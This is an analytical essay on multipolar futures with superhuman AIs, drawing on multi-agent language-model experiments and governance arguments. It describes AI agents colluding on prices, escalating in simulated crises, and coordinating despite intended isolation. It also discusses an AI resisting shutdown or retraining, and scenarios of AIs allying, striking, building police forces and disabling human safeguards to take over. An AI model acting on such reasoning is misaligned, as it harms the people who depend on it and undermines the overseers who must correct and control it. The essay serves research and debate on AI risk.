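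The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common. The results suggest competition can favour cooperation under the right rules, but the simulated society also became less diverse. In one game with contracts, three of the six models were eventually outcompeted. A multipolar singleton that became peaceful in this way would lose some of the variety of goals it was supposed to protect.

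Every contract in the experiment was also certain to take effect, so no agent could sign one, defect and then refuse to pay. The agents showed that they could write a useful contract and see why it was in their interest. The experiment did not address the harder problem of who would enforce contracts between superintelligences.

Cooperation can also change as agents pass on advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play the donor game, where they can give up resources to benefit others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents. Selection may not have caused these changes, because new agents might have drifted towards certain strategies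 whichever agents had survived.

The game that most resembles contributing to AI police is the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster. Human groups mostly contribute enough when the risk is high. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that language-model agents behaved the same way regardless of the risk. Agents like these might keep contributing to protection they don't need, or fail to contribute more when a rogue AI appears.

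### Agents that can read each other's code

Program equilibrium needs players that can work out what another program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens when any two of eight simple programs meet, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote the rest. Today's AI can therefore help verify an agreement, at least between simple programs.

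In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program received its opponent's code before play began. Some programs analysed that code and adapted to it, but they did not bind the models that wrote them.

### Negotiation and markets

Agents that disagree about a price usually manage to make a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents bargained over supply contracts, with private information that the other side could not see. A benchmark shows what perfectly rational bargainers would have achieved:

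| | Language-model agents | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Private information slowed these agents down but rarely prevented a deal. The delay reduced the value of what they agreed on by almost a third. Delay could do more harm between AIs whose relative power is changing, since a declining AI might attack before the talks end.

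*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds that, except for GPT-4o-mini, models closed more deals with members of their own model family than with other models. It suggests this may be because models with similar designs or training have more compatible negotiating styles.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, compared with a human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

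Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. In a game where two players each demand a share and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total, average demands ranged from about 32% to 51%. Two such demands would usually be compatible, so these models seem to agree closely enough on a fair split to avoid the clashes that DiGiovanni worries about. AIs that each wanted as much of the universe as possible might demand more.

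In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading real goods in an internal market on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 sales for just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. The agents were all versions of Claude, but they reached these deals while representing people with opposing interests in the price.

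Some AI agents negotiate better than others. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned an average of $2.68 more per item than those represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found large differences between models in the deals they got for their users, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In a multipolar singleton, a somewhat less capable AI might therefore accept a long series of poor bargains without knowing it. If each one left it with less to bargain with in the next, even small losses could add up to a large shift in power.

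### Price-fixing without a cartel

Companies that keep prices high together are cooperating against their customers. A cartel resembles a multipolar singleton in some ways, because its members have separate interests, restrain their competition, and punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

Several experiments have found that language-model agents hold prices above the competitive level. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone do not show that agents have formed a cartel. In a real cartel, if one seller cuts its price, the others must respond with cuts that make the first cut unprofitable. Agents may also charge too much because they misunderstand their market, in which case nothing would stop a cleverer rival from undercutting them. Similarly, nobody can tell whether any peaceful group of agents in these experiments would enforce its peace without testing what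 happens when a member cheats.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compares similar AI sellers with different ones. When two identical agents both gave heavy weight to future profits, prices rose by 22% with the model DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a more recent closed model. Prices rose less when the two agents differed, for example when one ran on a larger model. A simple instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost, below the level ordinary competition would have produced.

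This fragility is good for customers, but it suggests that a multipolar singleton may need its members to be alike if it relies on tacit cooperation, in which nobody states or enforces the terms.

### Simulated crises

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) puts nine models into a contest between two fictional nations. Each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only one side has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it uses them. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal to discuss violence is therefore a poor guide to how a model will act in a different setting. The game does not, however, test deterrence between equals, because the victim cannot strike back.

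In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models acted out a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the scenario emphasised coercion, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was the least aggressive overall. In one run, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest level of escalation but told few detectable lies, so AI police that looked only for deception would have missed the escalation.

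The closest experiment to a standoff between two AIs is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Full nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible, which is also a danger in commitment races.

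These simulations may partly measure what the models have learned about how leaders behave in a crisis. The prompt gives each model a nation to lead and a rival to face, and much human writing about such situations features people who do not back down. A model that escalates in this role might still negotiate peacefully over chips or electricity. However, somebody could give an AI a similar role in the real world, with similar results.

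### Why copies are a poor test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated on a shared project, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This shows that current agents can organise themselves without being asked, but it is weak evidence that AIs with different goals would live in peace.

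Similar agents working on similar tasks have little to bargain over, since a success for one usually helps the others. Each can also predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do itself. Two AIs with different final goals have neither advantage, so they need to strike a bargain, and each needs a reason to believe the other will keep it.

Experiments that compare identical with mixed groups have produced conflicting results. Mixing models ruined Claude's restraint in the orchard and weakened price-fixing, but it helped the weaker model at GovSim's lake. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), which used small and older models, each model largely kept its own habits in mixed groups. Mistral agents cooperated at least 94% of the time in mixed networks, about as much as among themselves, while Phi-3 agents cooperated 28% to 37% of the time. In a mixed society like this,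 some members could live off others for a long time, which would be peaceful but hardly stable if the losers could fight.

### From language models to superhuman AIs

The agents in these experiments get most of their goals from a prompt. In one of Rehm's tests, one sentence about how to think of the community raised the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An AI with a lasting final goal would not give it up because of a sentence. Depending on whether cooperation served that goal, it might cooperate or betray its partners more reliably than today's agents do.

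Today's agents also cannot gain power in most of these games. An agent that picks more apples does not become better at picking them, and it cannot disable its rivals or take over the computer that runs the game. The games therefore mostly leave out the dangers that matter most to a multipolar singleton, such as a member that grows faster than the others or a war that starts because one side is declining. Whenever a law or contract worked, it was software that enforced it, and no player could attack that software.

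The stakes are also low. An agent that starves in a simulated fishery loses some points, and its developer can restart the model immediately. Many of these games probably also appear in the models' training text. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in that text.

Intelligence alone does not produce cooperation in these experiments. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected more often than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 5.5 stripped the orchard even though it understood the game well enough to explain why it was doing so. But capable agents are not bound to fight, since the same kinds of models cooperated most of the time once they could rely on a contract. For superhuman AIs, much would therefore depend on whether they could build an enforcer as reliable as the software in these games, when each of them might be strong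 enough to attack it.

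## What place would humans have?

An enforcer that kept the peace among superhuman AIs would protect humans only if the treaty covered humans too. An order could meet all five of Turchin and Denkenberger's conditions and still treat humans the way people treat wildlife, even though the conditions require some of the AIs' goals to be better for humans than others.

Humans might gain a place in the order if aligned AIs among its members acted on their behalf, or if humans had something the other AIs wanted or feared. The AIs might also find their laws too useful to break just to take what humans owned.

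### Aligned members

An aligned AI could do things for humans that they cannot do themselves, such as inspecting another AI's code or following a negotiation that is over in seconds. It might not need much power, because humans need very little compared with the resources of a solar system. AIs that are merely indifferent to humans should be willing to leave them alone if they get something small in return.

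But a loyal representative can still fail to get a good result. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind that idea imagines local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also rush into commitments, or the weaker governments might reject any deal because they expect to eventually lose their power under it. The researcher is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

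### Would rights for AIs make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a way for humans to live safely even with misaligned AIs. Under current law, an AI is its maker's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals only partly match its own, and the AI has good reason to resist. Because governments would side with the company, the AI may regard all of humanity as its opponent.

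Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between humans and AIs. To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment would not change this, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose. A treaty against attacks would not work either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

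Courts can enforce small deals, however. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't pay. In their model, each side gets 3 from a completed deal. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001.

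Peace is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to keep it. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could help here too, by showing them that humans intend to trade.

The result holds only if the parties are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally only mean that more deals are needed. But if each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking a peaceful partner. Trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. A small chance after each deal that trade will end has the same effect as discounting.

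Peace based on trade also requires that neither side know when the trade will end. If an AI expected robots to replace all its human workers in ten years, it could plan to attack then, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

Among humans, trade seems to discourage war. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a later experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people who could expect to remain useful to one another, which might not be true of humans and superhuman AIs.

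Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by letting them earn enough to buy weapons or improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. Once an AI owns property, a court can fine it for breaking these rules. This works while humans run the courts, but in an order run by AIs, humans would have to rely on the AI police to enforce the rules against member AIs.

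The model also treats all AIs as a single player. In a multipolar singleton, each AI could get most of what it needed by trading with other AIs, so it would lose much less by destroying humans than the model assumes.

### Is a person's work worth the resources they use?

Humans might still find work with an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning he gives up less by doing the job than she would. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers and was short of chips might pay humans to look after its servers, so it could use all its computing time to search for primes.

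An AI, however, may have a use for the energy and land that keep a person alive, whereas the lawyer has no use for the accountant's food.

Suppose a person who maintains servers needs 10 units of energy a day to live. A robot could do the same work with 4 units of energy and some of the AI's computing time. The AI saves both by hiring the person:

| Situation | Value of the computing time saved, in units of energy | Total saved | Is this more than the person's 10 units? |
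|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Energy is scarce | 3 | 7 | No |
| Chips are scarce, but the robot needs a tenth of the computing time | 2 | 6 | No |

In the last two cases, the AI would gain by taking the person's energy and using the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would let humans "starve in the dark". But they expect an AI's time to become more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, which would make human help more valuable. If computing time became ten times as valuable while the robot became ten times as efficient, the AI would still save 24 units.

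A person could also starve without anyone breaking the law, because comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In the last case, the AI would pay at most 6 units a day for work by someone who needs 10 to survive.

The ability to resist may protect humans better than their work does. If taking the 10 units would use up 5 of them, the AI would gain only 5 by attacking. In all three cases, it saves more than that by hiring the person. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy things AIs value if they took over. AIs would have a strong reason to disable it before attacking, and it could go off by accident.

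### Shared law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for AIs to share our laws than our values. He compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Someone who owned a power station, for example, could live on its income even if nobody wanted to hire them, as long as nobody took it. If AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live comfortably in a world they barely understood.

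AIs might keep such laws because, if the strong could take property from humans, weaker AIs might fear being next. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the victims could not get it back and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

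But lawmakers can also exclude a group without frightening everyone else. European settlers in North America took land from Indigenous peoples, while their courts protected settlers' property from other settlers. AIs might just as easily draw a line between machines and humans. That would be harder if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and owed each other money, or if uploaded and augmented humans fell somewhere between the two.

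AIs could also take human property by changing the tax law. Governments often protect foreigners who cannot vote, partly because very high taxes would end a profitable relationship, but that incentive would not protect humans who contribute nothing.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests that humans could make AIs citizens of existing countries or help them found a democratic state of their own. Citizenship might give AIs an interest in preserving institutions that also protect humans. But an AI that could copy itself might soon outvote everyone else.

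### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, argues that misaligned AIs would ally against humans. AIs might find it easier to trust one another than to trust humans, because a human government has no source code that they could read, or rewrite to make it keep a promise. Humans could also threaten all misaligned AIs by shutting them down or building rivals. At first, humans would also own most of the computers and power stations that AIs wanted.

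AIs could build such an alliance in small steps. Goldstein suggests that they might begin by going on strike at companies that employ them, then pool their money for research and vote on common decisions. Eventually they could tax themselves to fund an AI police force to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs. That force might one day be strong enough to fight a state.

A war between AIs and humans could also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs. AIs may have no cities or civilians, which would make it harder for the two sides to settle on a limit both would respect.

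Against this, AIs that do not care about humans need not care about one another either. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, where any majority can remove everyone else, AIs might even choose humans as allies. Suppose there are three AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5:

| Power of humans | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The three AIs remove the humans and then live in peace |
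| 2 | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 remove the AI with 5 |

If humans have a power of 2, they are a useful partner because they and the AI with a power of 3 can together stop the AI with a power of 4 from taking over afterwards. At 0.5, they are too weak to do this, so no AI needs them. Humans need a power of about 1, a thirteenth of the total, to survive in this example.

Even very weak humans might be safe if attacking them would destroy enough resources. If humans had a power of 0.5, removing them would raise the three AIs' combined share of resources from 96% to 100%. If the attack destroyed more than 4% of all resources, the AIs would end up with less than before.

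An AI involved in a plot might do better by warning humans about it, if they could protect and reward that AI. If each of ten conspirators has an independent 10% chance of warning humans, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But AIs built from the same base model might all make the same choice, and a binding treaty could prevent any of them from giving a warning.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the merged agent Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. The danger is greatest if AIs learn to make binding agreements with one another before humans have an aligned AI that can join those agreements on their behalf.

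### Losing influence without an attack

Humans could lose their place even if no AI ever attacked them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on humans. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore mostly pay people to make things that people want. If AIs do the work, most people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

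States also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or give them a say in government. Culture could come to depend less on people too. An ideology that killed its followers used to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading it.

People might not notice at first that their share of the economy was shrinking, because they could be getting richer. If human incomes rose tenfold while the whole economy grew a thousandfold, the human share of income would fall from 100% to 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities, although entertainment might be almost free.

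This outcome could come about even if no AI wanted it. A company that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to one whose AIs decided faster. People could try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profited from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict and human agency. All its feedback loops make matters worse, whereas in history people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. Such upheaval would make a smooth decline less likely, but it might also end badly for humans.

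*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AIs could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why people could not deal with the problems as they arose.

Humans' place would depend on how early they act. Workers can stop an economy by striking only while it needs their labor, so a public that waited until the harm was obvious might already have lost its strongest source of bargaining power. AI police would not help, because no AI would have broken the rules. The members of a multipolar singleton could prevent the harm by agreeing to reserve enough land and energy for humans, but some of them would have to want this enough to bargain for it.

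### What kind of AI would competition favour?

Even if the first AIs cared about humans, their successors might not. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AIs. By selfish, he means behaving in ways that spread an AI's own traits at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Selection requires only that traits vary, that successful ones carry over into later generations, and that some spread better than others. AIs meet all three conditions because developers build many versions and copy the ones that do best.

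Small advantages could have large effects because AIs can multiply quickly. Suppose 1% of AIs spend nothing on human welfare, and this lets their numbers rise by 1% a week relative to the rest. They become the majority in about nine years, or in less than a year if the advantage is 10% a week.

An AI that cared about humans could avoid this disadvantage by first growing as fast as possible and helping humans later. But that would not help people who needed food in the meantime. A multipolar singleton could do better by requiring every member to contribute equally to human welfare, so that no AI fell behind by helping humans.

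Competition can also reward cooperation. A group that works together can defeat stronger individuals who act alone, if it can deal with cheats. Affection, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness probably evolved in humans because they helped people cooperate, and competing AIs might develop something similar for the same reason.

Fierce competition does not necessarily eliminate variety. Thousands of plankton species coexist in a fairly uniform ocean, even though they compete for light and nutrients. When one becomes very common, others can gain by specialising in exploiting it.

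Values like ours are most likely to emerge among AIs that have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. It also helps if they cannot always work out the best moment to cheat, because then a simple rule such as "do not steal" is worth following. Superhuman AIs might be clever enough to do without such rules.

AIs might also be kind only to those who could be kind in return. Humans value kindness, but as Salib and Goldstein point out, factory farms legally mistreat huge numbers of animals, and many consumers will pay very little to prevent it.

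## Is it better than a single ruling AI or a war between AIs?

If superhuman AIs treated humans as humans treat farm animals, a multipolar singleton would be terrible for people, but it could still be better than the alternatives. One is a single AI that rules the world and pursues its final goal, whatever that is. The other is a long, indecisive war between AIs in which humans die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry more about this than about a short war, which would soon lead to one ruler or a treaty and so matters mostly for the damage it does along the way.

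The three outcomes compare as follows:

| | Single ruling AI | Multipolar singleton | Long war between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from conflict | None once it rules, but rivals may fight to stop it | Little while the treaty holds, perhaps a great deal if it fails | Severe and continuing |
| Solving global problems | Easy | Possible, but slower | Only within each alliance |
| Correcting mistakes | Only if the AI allows it | Possible, unless the mistake is in the treaty | A defeat may remove a bad AI or a good one |
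| Permanence of bad values | Permanent everywhere if the AI has them | Perhaps permanent in part of the world | Nothing is settled, but war favours ruthless AIs |
| Exposure to threats | No rival is left to make them | The treaty has to prevent them | Constant |

A single AI with a good final goal would probably be the best of the three outcomes for humans, but one with a bad goal would be just as efficient at ruining the future, and nobody could stop it.

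### Which of Bostrom's advantages survive?

Bostrom's 2005 paper compared singletons of every kind with a world that has many independent powers at the top. A ruling AI and a multipolar singleton are both singletons in his sense, so the advantages and disadvantages he lists apply to both, though not equally.

A good ruling AI could prevent arms races, which waste resources even when they do not end in war, because it would have no rivals. The members of a multipolar singleton can agree to stop racing, but they must keep spending resources on inspectors and police, so they save only part of what a race would use. A ruling AI could also prevent the wasteful race to colonize space that Hanson describes, and a multipolar singleton could do the same if it can enforce its division of space.

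Bostrom also hopes that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. He worries that one state, group or person will gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. A singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. With many AIs, how fairly they are shared would depend largely on the treaty. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that AIs in a stalemate could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. This would stop one AI from taking everything, but it would also make permanent any inequality that existed when they signed.

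The remaining advantage of a singleton is control over evolution. Competition may favour beings that nobody would want to inherit the future, and a singleton could change which traits spread. A plural order is weakest here because its members are the competitors. A ruling AI can decide how many minds of each kind to create. Treaty members would have to agree to limit their own growth, and the fastest-growing AI would lose most by agreeing.

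Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that it makes the whole world depend on a single order. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, its people can leave, foreign inventions can reach it, and reformers can point to more successful countries. None of these remedies is available if the whole world has adopted the same ruinous system.

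A multipolar singleton could keep some of these protections. People mistreated by one AI could move to another's territory if the treaty guaranteed a right to leave, and members could copy institutions that worked better elsewhere. But members would have given up invasion for the sake of peace, and might also limit growth so that none could overtake the rest. The more secure the peace, the harder it would be to remove a member that treated its subjects horribly.

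Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger. A ruling AI could do this, but it could also abolish any of those societies whenever it liked. Abolishing a member of a multipolar singleton would be much harder, because the member would have its own resources and probably allies.

Some singletons would also be inefficient because they add bureaucracy. This would probably be worse with many AIs than with one, because they would have to negotiate with and inspect one another. However, a plural order may be less dangerous to create. Bostrom warns that imposing a singleton by force on powerful opponents would carry serious risks. AIs might instead join a treaty because each prefers it to fighting. He adds that preventing a singleton can also do serious harm, since a coalition that wanted to keep the world plural might have to start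 a war against the leader.

### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humans would be safer with many AIs than with one, even if most of the AIs were misaligned. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many AIs coexist instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humans will almost certainly have some superhuman advocates.

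Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% if there were only one AI. But the aligned AIs' expected share of power is 10% in both cases. Having ten AIs replaces a small chance that an aligned AI has all the power with a larger chance that aligned AIs have some of it.

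Whether this is an improvement depends on how many aligned AIs humans need:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |
| At least 6, a majority | 0.015% |

A single AI offers a 10% chance of a good outcome, so ten AIs are better if humans need only one or two of them on their side, and worse if humans need three or more. If the ten AIs decide everything by majority vote and the misaligned ones vote together against humans, a single AI would be hundreds of times more likely than the ten to produce a good outcome.

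The last result reverses if alignment usually works. If each AI has a 70% chance of being aligned, the chance of an aligned majority is about 85%, compared with 70% for a single aligned ruler. So if humans need a majority, having many AIs raises the odds when each AI's chance of being aligned is above 50% and lowers them when it is below.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority of aligned AIs might be enough to protect human interests, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Two aligned AIs out of ten could support whichever side offered humans the best terms. But a coalition that already had a majority would not need to offer anything.

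Aligned AIs may also be slightly less capable than others because alignment adds constraints. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this disadvantage an alignment tax. It could strengthen the case for many AIs. If one AI takes everything, a small disadvantage could keep an aligned AI from ever winning, but in a plural order, an AI that was 5% weaker than the others might still keep nearly a tenth of the power.

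### What would a small share be worth?

Suppose that aligned AIs end up with a tenth of all resources and that nobody interferes with how they use them. For someone who wants humans to live long and happy lives on Earth and around a few nearby stars, this is practically as good as having everything, because a tenth of the reachable universe is more than enough for that.

But someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are always twice as good would value a guaranteed tenth of the universe exactly as much as a 10% chance of all of it. For them, many AIs are better than one only if trade adds something, and Forethought expects trade to add little between parties that want unlimited resources for different purposes.

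Forethought says such cosmic ambitions are very unusual today, but thinks more people may adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligence or becoming very rich. In the meantime, it recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. This could create an almost ideal future by the standards of many of those views, while leaving nearly all resources for the others.

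A similar argument applies to moral views. Forethought points out that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. With more people in power, it is more likely that someone holds that view and can bargain for it. However, under majority rule, a majority that cares little about something could ban it even if a minority values it highly. A treaty that let a majority of members outlaw anything could therefore destroy much of the value of a small share.

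The aligned AIs would also have to keep their share. If they started with 10% and grew 1% a year more slowly than the others, they would have about 4% after a century and less than 0.1% after five centuries. Even 0.1% of the universe might be plenty for modest human wants, but by then the aligned AIs might be too weak to defend it. An aligned AI that ruled alone could grow slowly without losing its share, because it would have no rivals to outgrow it.

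### Would the AIs fail independently?

The 65% figure also depends on what a 10% chance of an AI being aligned means. It could mean that the available methods work for one AI in ten, more or less at random, so that ten AIs are ten separate chances. But it could also mean there is a 10% chance that the methods work at all. In that case, either all ten AIs are aligned or none are, and building ten gives no better odds of getting an aligned one than building one.

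The chance of at least one aligned AI may be somewhere between 10% and 65%. If the two interpretations are equally likely, it is halfway between, or about 38%. If the ten AIs come from only two base models, and all AIs built on the same model are aligned or misaligned together, it is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A world with hundreds of AI companies could be little safer than a world with one if they all trained their AIs in the same way.

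Greater variety would make failures more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it might also make different AIs harder to align by the same method. Suppose that developers use ten very different designs, and this cuts each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%. The chance that at least one is aligned is still about 40%, and it falls to 10% only when each AI's chance is about 1%. Variety is therefore worth a large loss in each AI's reliability to someone who needs just one aligned AI. But if someone values every extra star equally, halving each AI's chance also halves the expected value of the future.

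### Adding the losses from war

The example has so far assumed that the ten AIs live in peace. If they might instead fight a war that kills all humans, and humans otherwise need only one aligned AI, the plural order remains better than a single ruler until the chance of war reaches about 85%. At that point, humans' chance of a good outcome is 65% × 15%, or about 10%, the same as under a single ruler.

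This margin is less comfortable than it seems, because a treaty can break down in any year, whereas a single ruler takes power only once. If the annual risk of such a war were 1%, the total risk would pass 85% in less than two centuries. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if conflict is likely to persist, humans might be safer gambling once on a single AI being aligned. On balance, they still think it is more prudent to prefer many AIs.

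Their conclusion is harder to defend if AIs might cause great suffering to extort resources from one another. Suppose that a good future is worth 1, human extinction is worth 0, and a future in which AIs carry out such threats on a large scale is worth −10. A 5% chance of that future would cancel the advantage of ten AIs. A single ruler has no rivals to extort, though a misaligned one could still cause suffering while pursuing its goal.

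The number −10 is only an illustration, and people disagree strongly about how to weigh happiness against suffering. Forethought's warning about threats applies most strongly to the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. People who hold this view should care more about whether the treaty prevents threats than about whether they have an advocate among the AIs.

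### The case for many AIs

Defenders of plurality also argue that people seldom solve a difficult problem at the first attempt. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed to make GPT-4 safe without ever having seen it or anything like it. Developers learned to control such models reasonably well by making mistakes with earlier ones. They could not learn from the first superhuman AI if it took over the world, but they could do better with the next if the first were only one among many.

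This supports a period with many AIs more clearly than it supports a multipolar singleton. An order that stops every dangerous newcomer could also stop humans from building better AIs. Once the founding members had signed the treaty, their mistakes might be almost as hard to correct as those of a single ruler.

Developers might also be more careful if they expect many AIs rather than one. A company that spends an extra six months on safety may lose everything to a less careful rival if the first superhuman AI will decide the future, but it might lose only some customers if there is room for several.

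*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes how a single project could go wrong even before its AI took over. The chance to control the world would attract ruthless people, who might be the best at getting to the top. Thieves and extortionists would know where to attack. One organisation would also have fewer people testing its AI than a whole industry has, so the AI could deceive them more easily. Even if the project stayed honest, it might permanently impose values that much of the world rejected.

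Foresight Institute thinks that people who want to give one AI the right values are repeating an old mistake. In its account, political philosophers took centuries to move from asking "Who should rule?" to asking whether there must be a ruler. The framers of the United States Constitution mainly tried to prevent tyranny, rather than to design a government that would serve everyone perfectly. On this approach, a mediocre order that avoids the worst outcomes is better than a gamble on a perfect one.

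Foresight Institute goes further and argues that we need not worry about what AIs want as long as they can get it only through voluntary cooperation. An AI that wanted more resources would then have to offer something in return. But this assumes that someone has already made force impossible, which the AI police may fail to do. Voluntary cooperation would also do little for people who had nothing to offer.

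*Two AI Futures to Choose From* likens a plural world to democracy, which is messy and imperfect but avoids the concentration of power that caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. History supports this only in part. Totalitarian governments killed millions of their own people, but the two world wars broke out between rival powers that had no authority above them. Bostrom notes that those wars led directly to the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government.

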